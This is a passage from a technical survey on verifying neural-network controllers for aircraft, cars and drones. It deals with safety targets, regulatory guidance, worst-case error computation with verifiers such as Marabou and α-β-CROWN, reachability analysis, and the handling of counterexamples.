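| 0.05 | ±0.07 | 0.0022 | 11 |
| 0.1 | ±0.09 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 1 | all or nothing | 0.1 | 500 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 uses up almost the whole margin between 0.1 and 0.124. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are probably much more correlated, so the actual probability of a missed alert could be far above the target.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent but gives two reasons for keeping the formula. First, the formula only defines the requirements. Whoever verifies the finished system must use realistic, correlated image sequences and may not rely on the binomial model. Second, random failure lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Pai argues that requirements derived from random failure meet the target by construction, and that any network verified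 to satisfy them will meet it too.

The second argument fails if testers verify only the miss rate per image. A network that misses every image in 10 percent of approaches meets the limit of 0.1 but misses 500 times too many signs. This network would violate the first requirement on Pai's list, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the alert as a whole, so the argument holds if testers check the whole alert on real sequences. The limit of 0.1 is then a useful goal for training the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from that test.

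The target also covers only part of what can go wrong. Pai assumes that the camera works and transmits its images correctly, and that nothing else at the airport resembles a No Entry sign. The input distribution must also stay the same, because the miss rate changes if, for instance, an airport replaces its signs.

### What regulators and standards require

Pai wrote the paper because existing guidance tells developers to connect error rates to safety objectives but not how. The most detailed European guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks for performance metrics that conservatively estimate how often a learned component fails. It asks developers to add a margin for the difference between performance on known and new data, and then to work out how later processing,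 such as a voting rule, changes the failure probability. It also asks them to look for operating conditions, such as glare, in which errors concentrate.

The same document says that if a design duplicates a function to make it more reliable, the developer should check that the errors of the two copies are uncorrelated. EASA is referring to separate devices, but passing 12 images through one network is also a form of redundancy, so the same check would apply.

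EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. For now, the agency will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An alert that only backs up the pilot falls well below those levels.

Much of this guidance was still moving towards binding form in 2026:

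- According to EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as moving towards such requirements.
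- A third issue of the concept paper, published as a proposal on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a human present. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.
- The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying learned components, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that same month, still counted it among the standards under development. The work list in EUROCAE's *WG-114* schedules a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

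Pai's ideas have informed the work of the SAE and EUROCAE committees. Other engineers are working on the same gap in the guidance. *AI Safety* (2025), a rotorcraft conference paper, responds to EASA's request by connecting a yes-or-no classifier's performance metrics to the ways it can fail.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian in the dark. An overview by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also lists ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 5469:2024, on AI in safety functions generally. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among experts than a full ISO standard.

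Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method developed at the University of York, gives developers a structure for their safety argument. Its six stages cover the learned component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers finish each stage with a written argument and supporting evidence, and may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails. In the second stage, they translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the component, and a calculation like Pai's belongs here. AMLAS requires developers to justify the resulting number but doesn't supply a formula for it.

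In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) attach operating conditions to every such requirement. For example, a detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. They would state this requirement separately for each relevant combination of camera problems, such as a scratched lens or a displaced sensor. A limit for each condition can expose joint failures that an average conceals. If the braking alert had to meet its miss rate limit of 0.1 in glare as well as overall, the network that fails completely in glare would not pass.

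The number of conditions grows quickly. Scratches, dirt and other effects of use alone give 108 combinations, and multiplying across the paper's five groups of problems gives about 81 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most important ones to future work.

For learned controllers, the translation in the second stage may leave the requirements unchanged. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to networks trained by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The network controls the vehicle completely, and nobody can say in advance which single actions are right, so the requirements on the network are the same as those on the vehicle. A third requirement attaches a probability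 of 0.1 to collisions but doesn't make clear whether this is a maximum, which must be settled before the figure can be used in a fault tree.

### Collision probabilities from a verifier

A controller's error rate can be a poor guide to its accident risk, as it was for the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues instead calculate the accident probability for the whole control loop. They don't assume that the network's errors are independent, because a verifier determines what the network can do in each region of states.

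They tested an open-source collision-avoidance system that issues advisories to pilots to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending. The system has nine possible advisories and uses a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes as input the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. If they are also within 100 feet vertically at that time, it counts as a near mid-air collision.

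The method first divides the states into cells and uses the verifier ReluVal to list the advisories that the network could give in each cell. A cell with only one possible advisory can stay large. If a cell has several, the method splits it and checks the parts, down to a minimum size. This took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

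The second step is a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. Cells that contain a near collision get a probability of 1. The program then works out the probability P(c) for every other cell c:

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c')$$

A_c is the verifier's list of possible actions in cell c. Each action a has several possible outcomes. Outcome i has probability p_i and could lead to any cell in C_i. The formula uses the worst action on the list and the worst cell for each outcome, so it can overestimate the risk but not underestimate it within the model.

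The slippery floor from the first section, with its probabilities of 0.7 for the chosen direction and 0.1 for each of the others, shows the calculation. Suppose the worst cells it could reach have a probability of falling into the pit of 0.02 above, 0.13 to the right, 0 to the left and 0.05 below. Going up then carries a risk of

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.13 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.032

and going right carries a risk of

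0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.098.

The cell's probability is 0.032 if the verifier finds that the network goes up everywhere in the cell, and 0.098 if the network might go right at even one point.

Large cells can make this bound useless. In a simplified version where the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second, the upper bound on collision probability for the same networks was 1 with 340,000 cells, 0.372 with 2.3 million, and 0.0268 with 12 million. To save computation, the program mainly splits the cells where the worst and best outcomes differ most.

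For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft are in level flight and 40 seconds from being close horizontally, the probability of a near collision is less than 0.0473. For the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast, it is less than 0.0605. A similar calculation for the lookup table that the networks replace gave slightly lower probabilities. Simulations also gave lower values but showed the same dangerous regions, which suggests that the bound is reasonably tight.

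These probabilities are per encounter, so engineers would have to multiply them by the number of such encounters per flight hour to compare them with an hourly safety objective. If an aircraft had one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, the bound of 0.0605 would allow about 6 near collisions per 100,000 flight hours. Most encounters would start from less dangerous states, so the true rate should be lower.

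The guarantee also depends on the model of the pilots. Katz and colleagues assume a delayed response and a 20 percent probability, in any given second after an alert, that the aircraft accelerates against the advisory. The model draws the acceleration independently each second, so the probability of five seconds in a row against the advisory is only 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A pilot who misunderstands an advisory could easily keep doing the wrong thing for that long. The method therefore avoids assuming that the network's errors are independent, but makes a similar assumption about the pilots' errors. Adding the pilot's current misunderstanding to the state would fix this but require more cells.

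The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers that receive a few physical quantities. Katz and colleagues rule out images as inputs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add a model of the images to the analysis for control loops with a camera.

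## Computing a network's worst-case error

Once designers have limited how far a network may stray from a reference controller, one question about the network alone remains. Over a region X of states, is its output ever further than the threshold ε from the reference's output? A program can compute the worst-case error

$$\gamma = \max_{x \in X} |\kappa_{NN}(x) - \kappa(x)|$$

and compare it with ε. It can also search directly for a state where the error exceeds ε, which is often quicker because the exact value of γ then doesn't matter.

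Most methods rely on the structure of ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and returns max(0, z). The neuron is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 neurons. Most of these never occur, but it is hard to tell which ones do. The problem is NP-complete, as Clavière and colleagues point out, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

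### A network with two neurons

An earlier example had the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the reference u = −0.7x and a threshold of 0.5 for all states between −1 and 1. Suppose a network with two neurons imitates this reference:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x + 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad \kappa_{NN}(x) = 0.5 - h_1 + h_2$$

Its error is e = 0.5 − h₁ + h₂ + 0.7x.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5, h₂ between 0 and 0.5, and 0.7x between −0.7 and 0.7. Adding the extremes puts e between −1.7 and 1.7. This bound is correct but useless, because its upper limit combines values that can't occur together: h₁ = 0 requires x to be at most −0.5, while h₂ = 0.5 requires x to be 1.

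The exact answer comes from listing the cases:

| States | Neurons that are on | Error | Range of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | none | 0.5 + 0.7x | −0.2 to 0.15 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | first | −0.3x | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 1 | both | 0.7x − 0.5 | −0.15 to 0.2 |

The worst-case error is 0.2, so the network meets the threshold. The fourth combination, with only the second neuron on, never occurs.

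### Bound propagation and splitting

Intervals become more accurate on smaller regions. Cutting the states into four equal pieces gives these bounds:

| States | Interval bound on the error | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.2 to 0.15 | yes |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.35 to 0.5 | yes |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.35 | yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.65 to 0.7 | undecided |

Only the last piece needs another cut, and both of its halves stay within 0.45. Splitting this way concentrates the computation on the regions that are hard to decide. However, halving every input of a network with d inputs creates 2ᵈ pieces, so splitting suits networks with few inputs.

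Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Instead of passing numbers from layer to layer, tools such as α-β-CROWN pass on straight lines that lie above and below each neuron's output, which preserves the connection with the input. In the example, h₁ is never below x + 0.5, and h₂ is never above 0.25(x + 1) for states between −1 and 1. Therefore

$$e \le 0.5 - (x + 0.5) + 0.25(x + 1) + 0.7x = 0.25 - 0.05x \le 0.3$$

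The same calculation with lines on the other side gives e ≥ −0.3. One pass over the whole region therefore proves that the error stays within the threshold of 0.5. If the threshold were 0.25, the tool would have to continue, and it could split a neuron instead of the region, treating the states where the neuron is on and those where it is off as separate problems.

### Exact encoding and logical search

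Mixed-integer programming finds the exact maximum without listing every case. It describes each neuron by linear inequalities and a variable β that can only be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, the neuron's output h satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le m\beta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \beta)$$

With β = 1 these inequalities force h = z, and with β = 0 they force h = 0. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) use this encoding in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They get l and m from a method like interval arithmetic, and note that tighter values help the solver discard cases sooner.

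The solver starts by letting every β take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy to solve but overestimates the error, at 0.275 in the example. The solver then fixes β for the second neuron. The error is at most 0.15 with that neuron off and at most 0.2 with it on, and the state x = 1 reaches 0.2. The largest positive error is therefore 0.2, and the solver never had to split the first neuron. A second run handles negative errors.

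Solvers based on logical search, such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, determine only whether the error can exceed a given threshold. They assume that a state with too large an error exists and look for a contradiction. Each neuron is either off or on, and the solver considers the two cases separately only if the linear inequalities are not enough to determine whether such a state exists. For a threshold of 0.5, the relaxed inequalities already rule out a violation. For a threshold of 0.25, the solver would have to try the second neuron both off and on, and would find a contradiction each time. If some case leads to no contradiction, the solver produces a specific state where the network violates the threshold.

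### Encoding the reference

The error depends on both the network and the reference, so the solver needs a description of each. A linear reference law adds almost nothing to the solver's problem. In the example it added only the term 0.7x, and the law for the crosswind car was equally simple.

A predictive controller has no such formula, but its action is a piecewise-linear function of the state when the plant and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic. In principle, a program could list all the pieces. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, tried this for masses connected by springs. The simplest system had 2,235 pieces, and adding a second actuator increased this to 9,161. For four other systems, they stopped the listing after an hour.

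The alternative is to encode the conditions that identify the best plan. Suppose the reference chooses the action closest to −0.7x that does not exceed 0.5. It minimises ½(u + 0.7x)² subject to u ≤ 0.5, and the optimal action satisfies

$$u + 0.7x + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad u \le 0.5, \qquad \lambda = 0 \;\text{ or }\; u = 0.5$$

The number λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the action. At x = −0.5, the preferred action of 0.35 is within the limit, so λ = 0. At x = −1, the preferred action is 0.7, so the limit reduces it to 0.5 and λ = 0.2.

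The last condition is an either-or choice like the one for a neuron, so the same trick works:

$$0 \le \lambda \le M\beta, \qquad 0 \le 0.5 - u \le M(1 - \beta)$$

M is a constant larger than any value that λ or the remaining slack can take. If M is too small, the inequalities exclude real situations, and the solver could miss the worst error. Schwan and colleagues warn that a very large M can make the calculation numerically unstable, so they compute a suitable value by solving smaller optimisation problems. A full predictive controller needs one β for every limit at every planned step, as well as those for the neurons.

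This encoding fails for a general nonlinear optimiser. The plant equations are no longer linear, and the optimality conditions also hold for plans that are only locally optimal, so the solver could compare the network with an action that the real controller would never choose. The chemical reactors and the robot arm have nonlinear plants, so their designers relied on samples.

If the reference is known only from data, it cannot be encoded. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) distinguishes this problem from bounding the output of a known network, which tools like CROWN do. Its error bound grows with the distance to the nearest training sample and assumes a Lipschitz constant for the unknown function. In a simulation with several moving agents, the method lowered the average collision rate from 1.8 to 1.1 percent. The paper also measures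 how often the bound fails when the assumed constant is too small.

### Worst-case errors against predictive controllers

Fabiani and Goulart computed the exact gap between small networks and predictive controllers for six systems of two to four masses, with up to three actuators. Each actuator applies a force between −1 and 1, and the controller plans five steps ahead. They trained every network on 20,000 samples and ran the solver on a laptop:

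| Neurons | Worst-case error | Threshold | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 |
| 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 |
| 73 | 0.283 | 1 | 1,179 |
| 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 |
| 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 |
| 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 |

All six networks meet their thresholds easily, but the thresholds are generous. In the first two systems, a network that always returned zero would also pass, because the reference never commands a force larger than 1. Masses on damped springs come to rest by themselves. Meeting the threshold guarantees only that they stay within their limits and settle near the target. Fabiani and Goulart also chose a setting that permits larger errors but guarantees only a slower approach to the target.

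To guarantee that the masses reach the target itself, they also require the error to change slowly near the target. Their second calculation therefore finds the Lipschitz constant of the error. Four of the six networks met this stricter condition. The other two failed it but still performed almost as well as the predictive controller in simulation.

Adding an actuator to the smallest system raised the solver time from 13 to 225 seconds. Adding state variables increased it much less. The solver also returns the state where the error is largest, and Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding this state to the training data if a network fails.

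Schwan and colleagues applied the method to a power converter, an electronic circuit that changes one voltage into another. The state consists of a current and a voltage, and the action is the fraction of time that a switch stays closed. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in this fraction, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The network's worst-case error was 0.073, below the tolerated 0.1, so it keeps the converter within its limits and brings it close to the target from every state where the predictive controller has a valid plan. A simple linear law takes over near the target.

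The tolerance of 0.1 would normally cover the distortion that the converter's own switching causes. If the network uses 0.073 of it, only 0.027 remains for that distortion.

Schwan and colleagues also checked a network that imitates a predictive controller that has no built-in tolerance, so they had no threshold to compare with the network's worst-case error of 0.24. They instead proved directly that the predicted cost of reaching the target falls at every step under the network's control. This proof accounts for how the network errs as well as by how much. On a standard test plant, the conditions of Fabiani and Goulart gave error thresholds of 0.167 for staying near the target and 0.001 for converging to it. None of the networks that Schwan and colleagues trained met the second threshold, but the direct check proved convergence for most of them.

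Solver time grew exponentially with the number of neurons and also grew with the planning horizon. For larger networks, the direct check was faster than computing the worst-case error. Schwan and colleagues compare their method favourably with that of Hertneck and colleagues, which took 500 hours for the reactor in 2018. But the reactor is nonlinear, so the encoding used by Schwan and colleagues could not have handled it.

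### Checking ranges instead of errors

The same inequalities can prove that a loop is safe without measuring any error. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, add the equations of a linear plant to the encoded network. They start with a ten-sided polygon of allowed states. For each side, the solver finds how far the next state can move in the direction of that side. If no next state lies outside the polygon, it is an invariant set.

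In Karg and Lucia's example, a network with ten neurons passed this check. (They call the plant a double integrator, but the printed matrices describe an undamped oscillator.) To prove that the state also settles at the target, they adjusted the network's last layer so that it matches the optimal linear law near the target. They then showed that six steps are enough to bring every state in the polygon into the region where this law applies. Each step requires another copy of the network in the encoding, so six steps with ten neurons need at least 60 either-or variables.

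Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, avoids these variables. It describes a neuron by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, then relaxes the last equation to make the problem convex. The resulting bound is valid but may be loose. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) uses this method to compute an invariant set for a loop in which a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons imitates a predictive controller, but it does not compute the gap between the two controllers. According to *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019), the approach scales to networks with roughly five thousand neurons, and users can leave out some constraints to trade accuracy for speed.

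### A taxiing aircraft as a linear model plus noise

A designer can also measure the error first and then check whether the loop tolerates it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) does this for a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A generative network stands in for the camera, producing an 8-by-16-pixel image from the aircraft's sideways position p, its heading error θ and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. A second network estimates p and θ from the image, and a linear law converts the estimates into a steering angle. Together they form a ReLU network with seven layers.

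The team wanted to analyse a controller that acts continuously. Existing methods follow the control loop from one action to the next and add some overestimate at each step, so faster control makes their results worse. Standard reachability tools can handle continuous motion, but not when the equations include a neural network.

They therefore replaced the network with a simpler model. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and simulated short runs from each to see which states the aircraft passes through. They then fitted a linear formula for the steering angle in this slightly enlarged region, and took the largest differences between the network and the formula as limits on the noise:

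$$a \cdot x + b + n_{\min} \;\le\; \kappa_{NN}(x) \;\le\; a \cdot x + b + n_{\max}$$

The linear formula is the reference here, and the noise limits are the error threshold. The tool CORA calculates which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell with noise within these limits. If some states along the way lie outside the region of the fit, the program enlarges the region and repeats the step. Connecting each cell to the cells reachable from it shows where the aircraft can go over unlimited time.

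| Control frequency | States from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90 |
| 2 per second | 89 |
| 10 per second | 76 |
| 100 per second | 0 |
| Continuous, linear model with noise | 84 |
| Continuous, noise limits 10 percent wider | 83 |

The drop to zero at 100 actions per second reflects the analysis, since more frequent control usually improves steering.

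The continuous results are valid only if the noise limits hold at every state, but the limits came from samples. The team tried to verify them with two leading tools, α-β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80 percent of the cells, neither tool could prove or refute the limits. Most α-β-CROWN queries timed out after 12 hours, and nnenum mostly stopped with an error. Where the tools did reach a result, most cells satisfied the limits, but in a few the network exceeded them by around 5 percent, so the team widened the limits by 10 percent. The 83 percent figure therefore depends on limits that the verifiers did not confirm for most cells.

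ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect the form of the query caused the trouble, because the limits change with the input, as they did for the crosswind car. To use α-β-CROWN, they had to add connections that carry the input unchanged to the output layer. The same bottleneck could affect any check of an error threshold.

### Following the closed loop directly

Closed-loop reachability tools calculate which states the plant can reach with the actual network in control, so they need no reference or threshold. Clavière and colleagues favour this approach because most networks lack a complete specification. Their model also covers details that a threshold on one network would miss. The ACAS Xu controller switches between networks depending on its previous advisory, and each command takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on.

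The calculated sets grow because a box around the reachable states also includes states the loop cannot reach, and the next step starts from these as well. Tools such as Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 limit this growth by describing the states with polynomials plus an error bound, which keeps more of the relationship between the variables. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) notes that approximation errors still accumulate over time.

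Their own tool, DeepNNC, treats the whole run as one function from the starting state to the state at a chosen time. Suppose two runs start 2 metres apart and end with gaps of 10 and 9 metres to the car in front. If the final gap changes by at most 3 metres per metre of starting position, no run from between these two starting points can end with a gap below

$$\frac{10 + 9}{2} - 3 \times \frac{2}{2} = 6.5 \text{ metres}$$

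DeepNNC keeps adding runs where this limit is lowest until the limit is close to a gap that some run actually reaches. It treats each point in time separately, so errors don't build up from step to step. On the team's benchmarks, it was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock and 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0.

DeepNNC's speed comes with a weaker guarantee because it estimates the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far by a safety factor. If the true maximum slope exceeds this estimate, the calculated set can be too small. Tools that analyse the network's weights avoid this risk. The search is also nested, with one level for each state variable, so the number of runs multiplies with each added variable.

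All these tools normally cover a limited period, unlike a threshold derived from an invariant set. Designers must also repeat the analysis of the whole loop whenever they retrain the network. But the tools can prove that a network is safe even if it differs greatly from every known control law, whereas a threshold would reject such a network.

### What current tools can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes the 2025 round, which had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended benchmarks. The tools ran on computers of equal cost and read networks and properties in standard formats. Teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test problems, which limited how much they could tune their tools to those problems. ARCH-COMP,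 a competition for tools that analyse physical systems, has a separate category for closed loops with neural controllers.

Designers cannot infer from a good result on such benchmarks how large a network they can check against their own threshold. Finding the exact error of a 63-neuron network against a predictive controller took 35 minutes, far longer than Marabou needed for the crosswind car's much larger network. The crosswind network had two inputs and a linear reference, whereas the smaller network's reference added an either-or choice for every limit in the plan. Most queries for the taxiing aircraft failed, even though it had a linear reference and only four inputs. Designers can look into this early by running the intended query on a small trial network, with the real reference and the full region of states.

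## Reading a verification result against the threshold

When a verifier checks the crosswind car's network against its threshold of 1.25, it can produce a proof, a counterexample or neither. The verifier uses only the network and the threshold, so engineers still have to work out what each result means for the car.

### Below, above or undecided

If the verifier proves that the error never exceeds 1.1, the car stays on the road however long it drives, provided the wind, the sensor and the car behave as the model assumes. The car never gets further than 1.1 + 1.75 = 2.85 metres from the centre line, which leaves a margin of at least 15 centimetres to the edge.

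Suppose instead that the verifier finds a pair of readings where the error is 1.3. This exceeds the threshold, so the safety proof no longer applies, but the car may still be safe. If both readings are zero, an error of 1.3 can put the car off the road within three steps. If the current reading is 3 metres and the error pushes the car towards the nearer edge, the next position is still on the road for any wind and sensor error within the limits.

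In the third case, the verifier runs out of time. It has proved an upper bound of 1.4, and the largest error it has found is 1.0. The true worst-case error could be anywhere between the two, so the result doesn't show whether the network meets the threshold. More computing time or smaller regions may close the gap. Designers can also use the proved bound of 1.4 to adjust the rest of the budget. With a sensor error of at most 0.2 metres, the threshold rises to 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, so a slightly better sensor would complete the safety proof without further work on the network.

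Closed-loop tools can also fail to reach an answer. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that steered a simulated car through 1,000 random runs without a failure, but their reachability analysis could not rule out a violation after three steps. Both results could be right, because 1,000 clean runs show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.3 percent of runs fail.

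The team then changed the controller's action in 39 small cells of states, and the analysis succeeded. Simulated cars almost never enter several of these cells. Either the simulations had missed a rare failure or the analysis had been too pessimistic, and Kresse and colleagues do not determine which. The repair took 42 seconds, and determining which explanation was correct would probably have taken much longer.

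### Following up a counterexample

Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once. Daggitt and colleagues built Vehicle to translate counterexamples from the network's scaled inputs back into metres, which makes them easier for engineers to read.

The next check is whether the loop can ever reach the counterexample's state. If the crosswind car's network is accurate enough near the centre line, readings further out never occur. Proving an error of at most R − 2 for readings up to R, for example 1.0 for readings up to 3 metres, is therefore enough for a full safety proof despite the counterexample. A smaller region requires a stricter threshold.

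Other plants need a computer search. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. For each group of colliding states, their program computes the states one second earlier from which the networks' commands would lead there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches states where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which encounters begin. To make the search finite, they round the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so the program can run the networks on every grid point.

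If the state is reachable, or nobody can tell, engineers simulate the loop from it. Bak and Tran replayed each failing encounter on the original networks without rounding. When a replay ended safely, they made the grid finer and searched again. They usually found real collisions in less than a minute. Noise or slow pilots cannot explain these failures, because Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, pilots who obey every advisory immediately and an intruder that flies straight.

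A replay that ends in a collision proves that the modelled system is unsafe. A replay that ends safely is much weaker evidence if the loop has disturbances, because a different sequence of gusts might have caused an accident. The simulation should therefore search for the worst gusts and sensor errors instead of drawing them at random. Bak and Tran's results show how much random simulation can miss. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were converging in altitude, averaging 0.07 collisions per batch. About 93 percent of such batches would contain none. In these collisions, the own aircraft flew at up to 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

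The details of a failure help engineers choose a remedy. In one of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but this is already too late, so Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. In another, the aircraft is moving out of the intruder's path and the network turns it back into it, which is plainly a bad decision. In a third, the command flips just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. The aircraft have barely moved, but the network's input has jumped, so the angle's encoding is a likely cause.

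Kresse and colleagues warn that retraining a network to correct a bad decision changes the network everywhere and can introduce new failures. They fine-tuned cruise controllers for 200,000 more steps, and none became safe in all test runs. Retraining on a verifier's counterexamples did lead to proofs, but it required knowing in advance which states inevitably lead to a crash. It also changed the action for about half of the inputs in ordinary networks and for nearly all inputs in another type of controller. A retrained network has no guarantee until the verifier has checked the whole region again.

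Their own method makes local repairs. The program looks for a safe alternative at the failing step and, if there is none, goes back one step at a time until it finds an action with a safe continuation. Going back is often necessary because the car may already be too close and too fast by the last action before a crash. A solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the repairs are compatible, and the reachability analysis runs again. All five repaired cruise controllers passed, with safety guaranteed for unlimited time. The method works only for controllers that use a single action throughout each cell, and the team has tried it only on plants with few state variables.

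Engineers can also split the region and keep the part where the proof succeeds. Bak and Tran could not prove safety for the aircraft's own speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, but they could for 1,000 to 1,200. That proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It is complete for the narrower range, but the aircraft needs another safeguard outside it. The proof applies to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so the aircraft would have to fly with that version.

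If the counterexample lies where the plant tolerates larger errors, a threshold that varies with the state may be enough. The crosswind car, for example, tolerates larger errors towards the nearer edge of the road. For a reading x above 2.75 metres, the limit on these errors is

$$1.25 + 2(x - 2.75)$$

The new limit is 1.75 at a reading of 3 metres and 2.25 at 3.25 metres, so an error of 1.3 at 3 metres passes. The guarantee is as strong as before, and Marabou can check the new limit because it is still linear. Errors in the other direction must still stay below 1.25.

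If none of this works, the designers have to give the loop more margin, for example with a better sensor, a stronger reference law or a lower speed. They then have to redo the proof about the plant to get a new threshold, and check the network against it.

### Robust outputs can be wrong

Many verification results concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input barely change the output. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, define it for networks that output a number. A network f is robust around an input x* if

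$$\|x - x^*\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad \|f(x) - f(x^*)\| \le \delta$$

They also use a stricter version, in which the output may change by at most L‖x − x*‖.

Neither definition involves the correct output. A network that always returns zero is perfectly robust, but with readings of 3.25 and −3.25 its output differs from that of the crosswind car's law by 9.75, almost eight times the threshold. A robustness requirement that is too strict can also reject a correct network. If both readings change by 0.1 in opposite directions, the output of the exact law changes by 0.3, so a test with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 would reject a perfect copy of the law.

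Robustness is useful when combined with accuracy, as in Alsmeier and colleagues' bound for the states between samples. Suppose the car's network is within 0.2 of the law at every point of a 0.2-metre grid, and a verifier proves that the network's output changes by at most 0.4 within 0.1 metres of each point. The law changes by at most 0.3 over that distance, so the error is at most 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 everywhere. Covering readings up to 3.25 metres takes 33 × 33 = 1,089 robustness checks. Checks around only a few recorded situations would leave most of the region uncovered.

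Researchers have concentrated on local robustness because, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains, it still makes sense for images and text, where it is often impractical to write down what a network should do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) likewise treats local robustness as a ready-made formal specification. A controller with a known reference law, however, has a better specification available.

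Kessler and colleagues tested both kinds of property on one system, a simulated centimetre-scale drone modelled on a gliding seed. It steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a line that descends at 45 degrees. At one setting, they used the verifier Marabou to prove local robustness around 98.5 percent of the training points for an ordinary network and 99.7 percent for one trained to be robust. They then asked how far above the line the drone must be before the network is guaranteed to pitch it down, and found distances of 46 units for the ordinary network and 30 for the robust one. The horizontal positions in the data span only about 41 units. The team calls guarantees this wide useless in practice.

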